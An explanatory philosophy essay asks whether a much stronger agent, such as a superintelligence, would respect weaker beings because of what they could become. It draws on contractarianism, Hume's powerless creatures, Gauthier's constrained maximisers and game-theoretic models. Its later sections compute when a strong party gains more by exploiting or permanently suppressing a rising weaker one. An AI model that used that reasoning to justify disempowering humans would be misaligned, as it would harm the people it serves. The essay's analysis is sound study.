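# Would powerful agents grant moral standing to weaker beings because of what they could become?

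## What would it mean to grant moral standing because of what a being could become?

A being has moral standing if others owe it at least some consideration for its own sake. Almost everyone thinks that adult humans have it and that a fingernail does not. Philosophers disagree about many cases in between, including animals, fetuses, people with profound cognitive disabilities, ecosystems and, more recently, AI systems. In most of these disputes, humans are the stronger party and ask what they owe to the weaker one. But the question arises between any two unequal parties, and humans could be the weaker one. A far older civilisation or a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task) might surpass humans in ability roughly as much as humans surpass animals.

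On the trajectory view, a weaker being gets moral standing because it is on course, or able, to become a peer, meaning a being with enough power or ability that the stronger party must deal with it as an equal. An infant cannot bargain or keep a promise, yet people protect it far more firmly than they protect a dog of similar abilities, and one common explanation is that the infant will grow up. The same reasoning suggests that an agent far superior to humans might spare them because they could one day become its peers.

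### Standing, status and good treatment

The philosopher Allen Buchanan distinguishes standing, which a being either has or lacks, from moral status, which is comparative, since one being with standing may count for more than another. Agar (2012) adopts this distinction in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, as does Ladak (2023) in *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* instead uses "moral status" for both ideas and calls the highest degree "full moral status".

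That highest degree usually carries a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. Some philosophers add reasons to aid it and to share goods with it fairly. These duties would demand very different amounts from a powerful agent. Leaving an inhabited planet alone may require almost no sacrifice, whereas curing its inhabitants' diseases takes effort, and dividing their star's energy fairly could mean giving up a lot. So the claim that the strong would grant the weak standing is vague unless it specifies how much status they would grant. A being with very low status has a claim not to be killed for no reason, but a fairly ordinary reason might override that claim.

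The answer also depends on what the weaker being is supposed to become. Buchanan treats personhood, roughly the capacity to reason about what to do and to hold others to account, as a threshold above which every being has the same moral status, however intelligent it is. Agar thinks higher statuses probably exist, although mere persons could not adequately describe what qualifies a being for them. If Buchanan is right, humans are already persons, and even a vastly more capable agent owes them full protection whatever they might become. The trajectory view makes a difference only where the standard is equal power or ability, since a human can be a person without matching a superintelligence in either.

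A being can be treated well without being granted moral standing. Joel Feinberg observed in 1980 that a society that lacks tenderness towards infants may raise adults who later mistreat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups this with Kant's argument that cruelty to animals can lead to cruelty to people. Both may be good reasons for kindness, but neither is a reason for the sake of the infant or the animal. Nor does a strong agent act for a weak one's sake if it spares it because it fears revenge in a thousand years. Its restraint could be quite dependable, but it would end if the agent found a way to rule out the revenge. A trajectory argument may therefore show that the weak are safe without showing that they have standing.

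Even if powerful agents have good reason to grant moral standing to weaker beings, whether they would do so depends on their motives and circumstances. Dominant groups have routinely denied full status, or any status, to foreigners, racial minorities and women, although moral theory has little difficulty justifying their claim to it. To infer that the strong would grant standing because they should, one must also assume that power or intelligence brings moral insight and that this insight governs conduct. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) considers how a sentient superintelligence would regard humans, without making that assumption. He lists eight principles it might hold, including caution about who might be sentient, an interest in preserving diversity, and a tendency to put its own kind first. He gives confidence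 ratings that he calls subjective and offers no empirical evidence. None of the eight principles is based on what humans might become.

### What else could ground standing

The trajectory view has three main rivals, all of which look at the weaker being's present condition.

Some accounts base moral standing on a being's present power to help or harm others. They fit with contractarianism, the theory that moral rules are those that self-interested parties would accept for mutual advantage. Like contractarianism, they have trouble explaining why anyone would owe moral treatment to creatures like those David Hume imagined, which are too weak to make others feel the effects of their resentment.

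Philosophers more often base moral standing on the capacities a being already has. The leading candidate is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, while Kantians look to rational autonomy. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use a pair of abilities that John Rawls called the "two moral powers". Someone with the first can form their own idea of a good life and pursue it, and someone with the second can recognise fair rules and want to follow them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system without sentience could in principle have both and so be a person, though they do not think current systems qualify. Most such capacities come in degrees. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that a theory must therefore justify how much of a property suffices as well as which property counts. Defenders of the trajectory view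 similarly have to say how probable a being's rise must be, and how soon it must come.

Relationships are another possible ground for moral standing. Parents owe their own child things that strangers do not, and the philosopher Nel Noddings traces obligation in general to caring relationships in which the one cared for can respond. The usual objection is that a being's moral standing should give every moral agent a reason to treat it well, whereas a relationship gives one only to those inside it. A Martian with no tie to a human infant would have no such reason to spare it. The objection is especially strong here because the powerful agent may well be a stranger to the weaker beings. An AI built by humans would not be a stranger to them, but Van Belle has low confidence that it would favour its makers as family.

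Granting moral standing because of a being's trajectory, by contrast, relies on potentiality, the capacity to acquire a property one does not yet have. Philosophers have long disputed whether potential matters morally, most famously in debates about abortion. Those who think it does usually require that the being remain the same individual throughout the change, so sperm and eggs do not count as potential adults. Ladak reports a proposal by David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum to replace potential with expectation. On their view, what matters is whether the being will actually develop the relevant capacity, because if it will, what others do to it now will affect it later.

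### Three senses of "could become a peer"

The phrase "what a being could become" covers three claims. In the own-development sense, the being will become a peer if others leave it alone, as a healthy infant becomes an adult. In the uplift sense, it could become a peer if somebody else raised its abilities. In the lineage sense, the being itself may never become a peer, but its kind or its descendants will.

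Ladak's example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how the three senses differ. GPT-3 was never going to develop into anything by itself. It has potential in the uplift sense because its successors share much of its structure, so engineers could in principle give it whatever morally relevant capacities a later model turns out to have, and it would plausibly still be the same system. It might also have potential in the lineage sense, without any change to it, as an early member of a class whose later members have those capacities. Ladak doubts that the mere possibility matters much, because if everyone knew that GPT-3 would never gain such capacities, it is hard to see why it should matter that it could.

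Oddly, the uplift sense covers more beings the more powerful the stronger party is. Agar imagines cybernetic modifications that give a sheep the mental powers of a human person, and agrees that the sheep would then deserve a person's protections. To an agent able to do this easily, every sheep is a potential person. If the potential for uplift were enough for moral standing, almost anything that could survive the operation as the same individual would have it.

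The lineage sense has a different problem. Jeff McMahan imagines "Superchimps," chimpanzees with enhanced minds. If moral status followed the norm for the species, ordinary chimps would gain status once Superchimps outnumbered them, even though the ordinary chimps themselves hadn't changed.

Four cases make the differences easier to track. In each, a much stronger agent faces a weaker party: humans, who might rise; animals, which will not rise without help; a young civilisation that is certain to rise; and a person who can never rise because of a severe cognitive impairment that no intervention could remove.

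| Weaker party | Own development | Uplift | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Uncertain | Probably | Uncertain |
| Animals | No | Yes, if the agent is able enough | Only through uplifted relatives |
| Young civilisation | Yes, as a whole | Yes | Yes |
| Person who can never rise | No | No | Yes, if humanity rises |

The young civilisation is a harder case than it looks, because it is unclear whether moral standing would belong to the civilisation or to its members. Suppose it needs ten thousand years to become powerful. The civilisation itself will develop that far, but the farmers alive at the start will be survived only by their descendants. If standing belongs to the civilisation alone, the stronger agent could kill half the farmers without wronging anyone, provided the population recovered and the civilisation's rise wasn't delayed. If standing belongs to the farmers, they have it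 because of what other people will do long after they are dead.

A person who can never gain the relevant capacities is the hardest case for the trajectory view, because ordinary moral opinion gives such a person full status. Neither the person's own development nor uplift can justify that status, and lineage protects them only through other people's prospects. Theories that base status on present capacities have a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* traces the challenge mainly to accounts that base status on individual attributes. The replies it surveys include secondary grounds, which extend full status "by courtesy" or "by proxy". If no human could ever become the peer of a superintelligence, all humans are in such a person's position relative to it.

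### The explorers conjecture

An informal conjecture from an online discussion of space colonisation applies the trajectory view to the whole galaxy. The Milky Way is a little under 100,000 light years across, so a ship travelling at a twentieth of the speed of light would cross it in about two million years. Stops to gather resources might slow the expansion up to fivefold, to ten million years at most. Because sapient life takes billions of years to appear, an expanding civilisation would reach most living planets long before they had sapient inhabitants who could object.

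The conjecture's author holds that a planet with a primitive civilisation, or one that might merely produce sapient life some day, has some claim to its own system. This could apply even to Epsilon Eridani, a star less than a billion years old. If it had Earth-like planets, sapient life might arise there in four or five billion years. The fate of such systems depends entirely on who reaches them. "Good" explorers set up small outposts, use very little and protect the system, while "evil" ones strip it for their own purposes. The author argues that a mixture of the two would be unstable, sees no third option, and concludes that any group of minds ends up either respecting the weak or exploiting them. On this view, an AI that treated humanity as the evil explorers treat a primitive planet would plainly be misaligned, meaning that its goals would conflict with what humans want or what is good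 for them.

Commenters replied that there are intermediate policies. A conservationist civilisation could exploit every system with no life or only simple life, and spare those with complex multicellular life. If planets with complex life are rare, it would gain nearly as much as civilisations that exploit everything. Another commenter suggested that civilisations could expand fast and take as much space as they can without harming young civilisations, and the author agreed that this was possible. A third thought the outcome would depend on whether it is easier to destroy than to defend.

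The objection refutes the claim that no third option exists. It also reveals a disagreement about what earns protection. A planet of microbes may be on its way to sapience, so under the conjecture it has a claim to protection, but the conservationists would mine it because they judge life by its present complexity. Restraint need not be unstable either, because a civilisation that spares only a few systems can spread almost as fast as a ruthless one, so exploiters need not crowd it out. This leaves a weaker and more plausible claim, that how a group treats the weak may depend on which policies survive competition.

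### Some vocabulary from game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome. It can reflect concern for others, so an agent that minds the suffering of animals has a lower payoff when they suffer. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody gains by changing their own while the others keep theirs, though the outcome can be bad for everyone.

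The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard example. Suppose two civilisations can each respect the other's territory or raid it. If neither raids, each gets 3, and if both raid, each gets 1. If only one raids, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by raiding whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both raid and get 1, although both would prefer 3. The dilemma arises only if each side can hurt the other.

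Repetition can change the result, depending on how much the players care about later rounds. *Discounting* means counting a future payoff for less than a present one. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, a payoff of 1 that is n rounds away is worth δⁿ now. Suppose each civilisation shows respect until the other raids, then raids in every later round. Lasting respect is worth 3/(1 − δ), while a raid today brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Respect is worth at least as much as raiding when δ is 0.5 or more. Discounting also makes distant benefits worth much less. A benefit of 1,000 that is a hundred rounds away is worth about 6 today at δ = 0.95, and about 366 at δ = 0.99.

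This kind of cooperation needs a future with no known end. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines backward induction as solving a game by finding the best final moves first, then working back towards the start, taking the later moves as given. If both civilisations know that round ten is the last, both raid in round ten, since no round follows. Respect in round nine therefore can't secure respect in round ten, so they raid in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

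Whether real agents reason this way is a separate question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* discusses whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes, and then whether the theory predicts what people do. Neither answer settles what a player morally ought to do.

When two parties can make a deal, how they divide the gains depends largely on the *disagreement point*, which is what each gets if bargaining fails. Suppose cooperation would produce 100 units, and without a deal the strong party gets 90 and the weak party gets nothing. Only 10 units are then open to negotiation, and splitting them evenly leaves the strong party with 95 and the weak party with 5. The weak party can get more if it has *leverage*, the ability to withhold something the strong party needs or to harm it. If the weak party can credibly threaten 20 units of damage, the strong party would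 get only 70 without a deal. The gain from a deal rises to 30, and splitting it evenly leaves the strong party with 85 and the weak party with 15.

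## If morality rests on mutual advantage, are the powerless left out?

In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, David Hume concluded that the strong could owe the weak kindness without owing them justice. He argues that people have rules of justice only because the rules are useful. If everyone had more than enough, nobody would bother to divide up property. In a shipwreck or a famine, when keeping the rules would mean dying, people drop them. Hume then imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they can never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Humans should treat these creatures gently, under what he calls "the laws of humanity", but would not owe them justice. The creatures could own nothing, since they would have to hand over whatever humans wanted.

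The creatures in this passage lack only power. They are rational, they can obey orders and resent them, and many philosophers would call them persons. The political philosopher Brian Barry observed in 1989 that humans would be in the creatures' position if they met a species with advanced enough technology.

Hume thought his description plainly fitted animals, but he was more critical of its use against people. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves that far above the native peoples of America, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. He also wrote that men in many countries had reduced women to something like slavery, though he believed women could usually break the men's alliance. Baier (1980) argues in *Hume on Resentment* that women were the case Hume really had in mind. Hume's earlier *Treatise* had not made equality of power a condition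 of justice, but it had discussed the special duties of chastity that society imposed on women. That discussion raised the question of whether women had any part in making those rules.

### How much does gentle usage protect?

Hume's defenders usually reply that he excluded the creatures from justice but not from morality. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, accepts this but considers the remaining protection inadequate, though better than nothing.

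Humanity in Hume's sense is a disinterested preference for the happiness of others over their misery. It can extend to anyone, including strangers, the dead and characters in plays. But people mostly act on it for those close to them, which Hume thought a sensible arrangement of nature. Even when the sufferer is close to them, people who feel pity and do nothing have usually broken no rule, although Hume recognises some duties, such as a parent's to a child.

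Zagorac also objects that gentle usage leaves the inequality in place. The strong act considerately once they have satisfied their own interests, but the weak most need protection when their interests conflict with those of the strong. The strong also decide what counts as good treatment. In an example she takes from Michael Ridge, people with an advanced spaceship find a planet facing ecological disaster. The inhabitants understand the danger but refuse to leave. The visitors move them anyway, to a planet where they will live just as well, and are convinced they have done good. Nothing in humanity, as Hume understands it, would stop the visitors, or correct them if they were wrong about what was good for the inhabitants.

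Baier reads Hume more charitably. She points out that children don't make the laws, yet adults can agree on laws that give them rights. The strong could do the same for powerless creatures. On her reading, Hume means only that the creatures cannot depend on the strong to do so. This claim is weaker, and easier to defend, than the claim that the powerless can have no rights.

Zagorac adds that the line between insiders and outsiders can move. Creatures that found a way to resist could press for new rules, and the strong might also decide that including them was in the public interest. Until then, a creature's prospects make no difference to Hume's test, because a people that will be powerful in a thousand years still cannot resist today. The strong might treat such a people well now for the sake of later rewards, but that is a separate question, which depends on how they value the distant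 future.

### Hobbes and the power to hurt

A century before Hume, Thomas Hobbes based his political theory on a rough equality of power. As Davis (2017) explains in *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism*, the weakest person can still kill the strongest, with a weapon or with help, so everyone has a reason to give up the freedom to attack in return for safety. An agent that nobody could hurt would have no such reason. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon had already said that anyone able to do injustice with impunity would be mad to agree to refrain from it.

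Hobbes also held that a promise made out of fear is binding where no law forbids it. In Davis's illustration, a farmer with a stockpile of weapons makes his unarmed neighbour help with his harvest, and in return she keeps her crops and her life. Hobbes would call this a valid contract. So an agreement between very unequal parties can leave both better off than violence would, while giving the weaker one almost nothing.

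### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive a fairer morality from self-interest. He assumed the parties might care nothing for one another, because he wanted morality to give even such people a reason to behave well. The obstacle is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the agreement even after both have agreed to cooperate.

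Gauthier's solution was to ask which kind of agent does better. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the action it expects to benefit it most. A constrained maximiser keeps its part of a fair joint plan even when it could gain by cheating. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) quotes the full definition, under which a constrained maximiser cooperates only when it expects to do better than it would if nobody cooperated. If it thinks its partner will probably cheat, it behaves like a straightforward maximiser.

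Being constrained can benefit an agent because others can partly tell who is trustworthy. Gauthier called agents who can be read in this way "translucent". *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) explains this to mean that each agent has a reasonably good chance of identifying the others' types. Agents who look trustworthy get offers of cooperation that known cheats do not, and being trustworthy is the surest way to look trustworthy.

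*Morals by Agreement* gives a precise condition for how good people must be at reading one another, which *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) reproduces. An agent gets 1 if it cheats a cooperative partner, u₂ if both cooperate, u₁ if neither does, and 0 if its partner cheats it, with u₂ greater than u₁. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it mistakes the other for a cooperator and gets exploited with probability q.

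Every agent can expect u₁ as a starting point. A constrained maximiser gains u₂ − u₁ whenever it meets and recognises another of its kind, which happens with probability rp. It loses u₁ whenever someone exploits it, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. Its expected payoff is therefore

u₁ + rp(u₂ − u₁) − (1 − r)q·u₁.

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u₁ each time it exploits somebody, with probability rq, so it can expect

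u₁ + rq(1 − u₁).

Constraint pays when the first amount is larger than the second. Taking u₁ from both sides and dividing by rq(u₂ − u₁) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁) + (1 − r)u₁ / [r(u₂ − u₁)].

If u₁ is 1/3 and u₂ is 2/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r. When half the population are constrained maximisers, the threshold is 3, so two of them must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as one is to fall for a cheat. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, both types can expect 0.4. If p rises to 0.8, the constrained maximiser can expect about 0.43, while the cheat still gets 0.4. Constraint is harder to sustain where it is rare, and the threshold rises to 11 if only a tenth of the population practise it.

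Critics doubt that Gauthier's argument works even between equals. Mintoff notes that two constrained maximisers may each be waiting for a sign that the other will cooperate, in which case neither starts. Defining them as agents who cooperate with other constrained maximisers solves this, but the definition is circular. Richmond Campbell proposed that they look for some other trait, such as a readiness to return cooperation when the partner has moved first. Gauthier also treats r, the share of constrained maximisers in the population, as fixed while an agent chooses its type, although everyone else is supposed to be choosing too. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, concludes that the argument holds only for a single newcomer to a population of simple rule-followers.

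### A partner with nothing to offer

Even if Gauthier is right about equals, his condition depends on the gain from cooperation, u₂ − u₁, which appears in the denominator of both terms. When half the population are constrained maximisers, the right-hand side reduces to 1/(u₂ − u₁). A gain of 1/3 gives the threshold of 3, a gain of 0.1 gives 10, and a gain of 0.01 gives 100. Since p cannot exceed 1, an agent in the last case would have to fall for fewer than one cheat in a hundred, even if it never failed to recognise a fellow cooperator. As the gain approaches zero, the threshold rises without limit, so restraint towards a partner that adds nothing is never to the agent's advantage.

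This applies only loosely to Hume's creatures, because the model describes a population in which anyone can cheat anyone. A helpless creature can't exploit its master, so dealing with it carries none of the risk that q represents. But it also can't refuse its master anything. If the master can take by force everything it would get by agreement, it gains nothing by keeping the agreement, however trustworthy both sides are. The definition of a constrained maximiser leads to the same result, because such an agent cooperates only when it expects to get more than it would without cooperation, and it expects no such gain from the powerless.

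Leverage restores some of the incentive to include the weak. People often work better willingly than under guard, for instance, and guards cost money. A strong party that wants skilled or inventive work may therefore need the consent of the weak, who can withhold it.

Gauthier relied on this when he added a limit on how the parties may behave before they bargain. His proviso forbids anyone to improve their own position by making another person worse off than that person would have been without them. Bargaining must start from positions that respect this limit, so the armed farmer could not count his threats as an asset. Gauthier defended the proviso with a story about masters and slaves. A young master suggests freeing the slaves, who would then serve willingly and save their masters the cost of whips and guards. The masters free them, and the former slaves stop serving. They had accepted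 those terms only because they were coerced, so they had no reason to keep to them once the coercion ended.

If the strong obeyed the proviso, it would protect the weak from conquest, enslavement and the stripping of their planet. It might also give some weight to what a people could become, because using up resources that a young civilisation would otherwise reach in ten thousand years would make it worse off. But it would not require the strong to help the weak. Gauthier accepted that a rich man may feast while a poor woman starves at his gate, and that she may not even take the crumbs if he enjoys feeding them to his birds.

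The larger difficulty is that Gauthier's argument for obeying the proviso depends on wanting the other side's willing cooperation. The masters in his story needed servants. If they had owned machines that did the work, the former slaves' refusal to work would not have hurt them, and they would have had no self-interested reason to stop taking the former slaves' land. The proviso would still describe a fair starting point, but Gauthier has no argument that would persuade the masters to accept it.

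Weak parties with something to offer may still get bad terms. Gauthier thought that rational agents would hold out for a fair share. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that each agent would do better to accept any profitable deal while the others kept exploiters in check by holding out. Koons gives a numerical version of this problem. If two agents both hold out for fair terms, each gets 2. If both accept whatever the exploiters offer, each gets 1. If only one holds out, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both accept the bad terms.

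Koons's remedy is a stricter rule, under which an agent refuses to deal with exploiters and with anyone willing to deal with them. Once nearly everybody follows the rule, nobody gains by abandoning it. He adds that there are as many versions of the rule as there are conceptions of fairness. A group of strong agents could therefore sustain a boycott of any member that mistreated the powerless, a possibility that Gauthier's two-party reasoning leaves out. But a rule that ignored the powerless could be just as stable, and the group would give up less by following it. Mutual advantage alone gives the group no reason to choose the more generous rule.

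### Is power the wrong thing to look at?

Gauthier himself wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality tied to mutual benefit. Many philosophers regard this as a refutation of his theory.

In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, Barry (1989) takes animals as his example. People can train some animals to observe rules, but a trained dog isn't taking part in a shared moral practice in return for good treatment. So if morality consists of mutually beneficial restraint, humans have no direct duty to spare animals suffering. Barry thinks this mistakes a bargain, which depends on what each side can get, for a moral judgement, which has to withstand impartial appraisal. Animals' suffering counts in that appraisal whether or not they can do anything about it. He agrees with Peter Singer that if animals' interests have almost any weight, much of what humans do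 to them is wrong.

Allen Buchanan generalised the point in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). Reciprocity theories give rights only to those who can contribute to cooperation or disrupt it. Subject-centred theories base rights on features of the individual unrelated to bargaining strength, such as needs or the capacity to suffer. Buchanan objects that reciprocity makes a person's basic rights depend on their strategic position, which can change while the person stays the same. For example, a people might trade its labour to a richer neighbour that later invents machines to do the work more cheaply. If the neighbour is also too well armed to fear an attack, reciprocity implies that it no longer owes that people any duties of justice. Buchanan also stresses that who can contribute depends partly on how a society organises cooperation. Someone who can't read can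 contribute fully in a farming village but may be close to unemployable in a modern city. The strong often choose these arrangements, so they also influence who has anything to offer.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), traces the fault to confusing the people who make the rules with the people whom the rules are for. Contract theories let only the parties to the contract make the rules, then assume that the rules exist for the same parties. Zagorac reports Nussbaum's complaint that Hume's criteria exclude women, animals and people with physical or mental disabilities. Baier's remark about children shows how easily the two groups can differ.

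These objections are strong as claims about what the powerful ought to do. Few people believe that torturing a helpless creature becomes acceptable when it can't retaliate, and a theory with that implication needs more support than Gauthier's contested argument gives it. A contractarian can answer that the critics are addressing a different question. Gauthier wanted to give a reason to someone who cares about nobody else, and the victim's capacity to suffer isn't a reason for such a person. Impartial appraisal only moves people who care about being impartial. Contractarianism therefore survives the criticism as an account of how a purely self-interested agent would behave, and its forecast for the powerless is bleak. How far it applies to other agents depends on how much they care about anything besides their own advantage.

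### Standing on loan

Christopher Morris gives a less harsh contractarian reply in *Moral Standing and Rational-Choice Contractarianism* (1991). He distinguishes beings that have moral standing because others need their cooperation from beings that get it because people whose cooperation is needed care about them. Parents, for example, love their children, including those who will never be able to cooperate with anybody. They will refuse to join an agreement that leaves their children unprotected, and the others agree to protect the children because they need the parents' cooperation.

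The reply covers both infants and permanently impaired people without appealing to what either might become, and it fits the way many legal protections came about. But it works less well for beings whom nobody powerful loves. Barry made this criticism of the philosopher David Richards, who hoped that the parties' natural sympathy for animals would protect them. Barry observes that this sympathy varies greatly across times and places, and that people direct most of it towards pets, leaving little for animals they regard as food, game or pests. Most of the suffering people cause animals comes from the pursuit of profit or scientific publication, so a general dislike of cruelty does little to prevent it.

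Someone who has moral standing only through a protector is also only as secure as that protector's bargaining position. A mother can protect her child when she bargains with people who need her. If they both face an agent that needs neither of them, she has nothing to bargain with, so both lose their protection. If humans are the weaker party, they could protect one another in this way only while some of them still had leverage.

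Morris also accepts that standing is unequal. On his account, standing holds between particular parties, so a being may have it in relation to some agents but not others. This position is consistent, and it avoids drawing conclusions that mutual advantage can't support. But it gives up the idea that a being's standing is a reason for every moral agent to treat it well. Philosophers who want to keep that idea usually turn to the contractualism of John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, which starts from people who already regard one another as equals.

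### Britain and the slave trade

Self-interested reciprocity can also serve as a prediction about how the strong behave, whether or not they should behave that way. Barry rejects Hume's conditions as a theory of justice but thinks that they have "impressive explanatory power" when read this way. They account for how victorious armies have treated the defeated, how European settlers nearly exterminated native peoples in North America and Australia, and how humans treat animals, all cases in which the victims could not retaliate effectively.

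If the prediction were strictly true, no powerful group would bear heavy costs for people who could never repay it. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape examined a counterexample in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, then spent sixty years suppressing other countries' trade with naval patrols off West Africa and diplomatic pressure. Kaufmann and Pape estimated that this cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year. The Africans it protected could not reward Britain, and no politician expected them to become its peers. A wish to deny rivals the profits Britain had given up could explain some of the diplomacy, but it is a poor explanation for so large a loss over two generations.

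The British abolitionists were mainly Protestant Dissenters and evangelicals, and Kaufmann and Pape found that they were driven less by a belief in the equality of all people than by a wish to cleanse their own society of sin. They were a minority, but the main parliamentary factions were closely matched, so governments needed the abolitionists' support and acted against the slave trade in exchange. Kaufmann and Pape call this "saintly logrolling" (logrolling is the trading of votes).

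The case refutes the strict prediction, but it is only one case, and Kaufmann and Pape chose it because it was extraordinarily expensive. Britain had been one of the largest slave-trading nations for more than a century before 1807, as we would expect from Hume's conditions. Enslaved people also had some power. The revolution that began in Haiti in 1791 had shown slave-owners everywhere what enslaved people's resentment could lead to.

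The abolitionists were not acting on what Africans might one day become, so their campaign does not support the trajectory view. It fits Morris's account much better. People who could bargain with their votes cared about the slave trade for their own reasons, and they used their leverage on behalf of people who had very little. For this to work, the strong side had to be divided and include a minority whose support the others needed. A single agent with one settled set of aims would contain no such minority.

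## Does the prospect of future power protect the weak or put them in danger?

A single powerful agent that answers to nobody could still have a selfish reason to spare the weak if it expects them to become powerful, because they might later reward those who treated them well and punish those who didn't. But the same expectation could also give it a reason to crush them while it can.

### Who would repay restraint, and why?

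The prospect of a later reward can influence the strong now only if the weak will remember how the strong treated them. This condition is hard to meet over ten thousand years, because those who give the reward will be distant descendants of the people the strong spared. They must inherit the record and also feel obliged to return a kindness shown to their ancestors.

The weaker beings must also be able to tell later who showed them kindness. Explorers who leave a living planet alone may leave no trace, in which case its later inhabitants couldn't distinguish them from explorers who never came. A civilisation that wants credit for its restraint has to leave evidence of its visit, and others might forge such evidence.

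The hardest condition to meet is that the weak need a reason to reward past restraint once they are strong, when a reward can no longer produce more of it. A self-interested newcomer to power would trade with anyone who had something useful to sell, including its former exploiters, and would give nothing away to its former protectors. It might still reward its protectors if it is grateful by nature, or if other civilisations are watching and it wants a reputation for returning favours. Gauthier's constrained maximisers would keep a promise to reward restraint, but the strong would have to recognise that trait in people who do not exist yet.

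### Restraint, exploitation and suppression

Suppose a strong party can gain 1 per period by exploiting a weak one. The weak party is certain to reach parity after 20 periods, and from then on it will give the strong party 2 per period if it was spared and nothing if it wasn't. With a discount factor of 0.95, a payoff of 1 per period forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 today.

Restraint brings nothing for 20 periods and 2 per period afterwards, which is worth 2 × 0.95²⁰/0.05, or about 14.3. Exploitation until parity is worth (1 − 0.95²⁰)/0.05, or about 12.8. Restraint is therefore slightly better, but only if the strong party is at least about 90 per cent sure that the reward will come.

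It also has a third option, which is to pay a one-off cost to stop the weak from ever rising and then exploit them for ever. Permanent suppression is worth 20 minus that cost, so it beats restraint whenever the cost is below about 5.7. The results change considerably with the delay:

| Periods until parity | Value of restraint | Value of exploitation | Suppression is best if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
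| 10 | 23.9 | 8.0 | Never best |
| 20 | 14.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 8.6 | 15.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 19.9 | 0.1 |

If parity is 13 or fewer periods away, the strong party does better with restraint than with suppression, even if suppression uses no resources. If parity is 22 or more periods away, it does better with exploitation than with restraint. It would give up the most to suppress the weaker party when parity is about 22 periods away. When parity is a hundred periods away, the reward for restraint is worth almost nothing today, but the strong party would also give up almost nothing today to prevent the weaker party's rise.

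All this assumes that the strong party believes it will get the reward. If it doesn't, it can only choose between exploitation and suppression, and suppression is worth 7.2 to it when parity is 20 periods away and 12.0 when parity is 10 periods away. Being close to power therefore protects the weak only if the strong trust them, and otherwise puts them in danger.

The strong party can also delay suppression. If suppression costs the same at any time, its best plan is to exploit the weak for 20 periods and suppress them in the last, when discounting has cut the cost to 38 per cent. That plan beats restraint whenever suppression costs less than about 15. However, a growing people usually becomes harder to suppress, so delay can raise the cost.

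The threat of revenge can deter new exploiters while giving past ones more reason to suppress the weak. Suppose that after parity the weak impose a loss of 1 per period on anyone who exploited them. Exploitation is then worth only 5.7, so a party that hasn't yet exploited them has a much stronger reason to hold back. But a party that already has, and can't hope for a reward, would now give up as much as 14.3 to suppress them, about twice the 7.2 it would give up without the threat. A people gaining power might therefore be safer if it could credibly offer its past exploiters an amnesty.

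### Why a promise may not be enough

The theory of war explains why the strong might not believe the weak when they promise good terms in advance. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing cannot commit to keeping its promises once it is stronger.

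In a simple numerical example of his model, two states divide a benefit of 1 in every period. The discount factor is again 0.95, so the whole stream is worth 20. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. The rising state would win with probability 0.1 today, but with probability 0.5 from the next period onwards. War reduces the declining state's payoff by 4.

Next period, the declining state could expect 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6 from a war. The rising state will therefore offer it 0.3 per period, which is also worth 6, and keep the other 0.7. Today, however, the declining state can expect 0.9 × 20 − 4 = 14 from a war. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the entire benefit now and 0.3 in each later period, or about 6.7 in all, so it attacks.

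Both states would have preferred a permanent split that gave the declining state 0.75 per period. It would get 15 instead of 14, and the rising state would get 5, when war offers it at most 2. But by the next period the rising state could demand 0.7 and get it, and both states know this today. With p₁ and p₂ as the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and c as the declining state's cost of war, Fearon's general condition for an attack is

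δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In the example, the left side is 0.375 and the right side is 0.01.

The declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It doesn't expect an attack, and neither state is eager for war or mistaken about the other. More patience makes matters worse, because a higher δ raises the left side and lowers the right. Patience had the opposite effect in the earlier comparison, where restraint is worth about 164 and free suppression 100 at δ = 0.99 and a delay of 20 periods. A patient agent cares more about a distant reward if it trusts the promise, but without that trust it cares more about its own decline.

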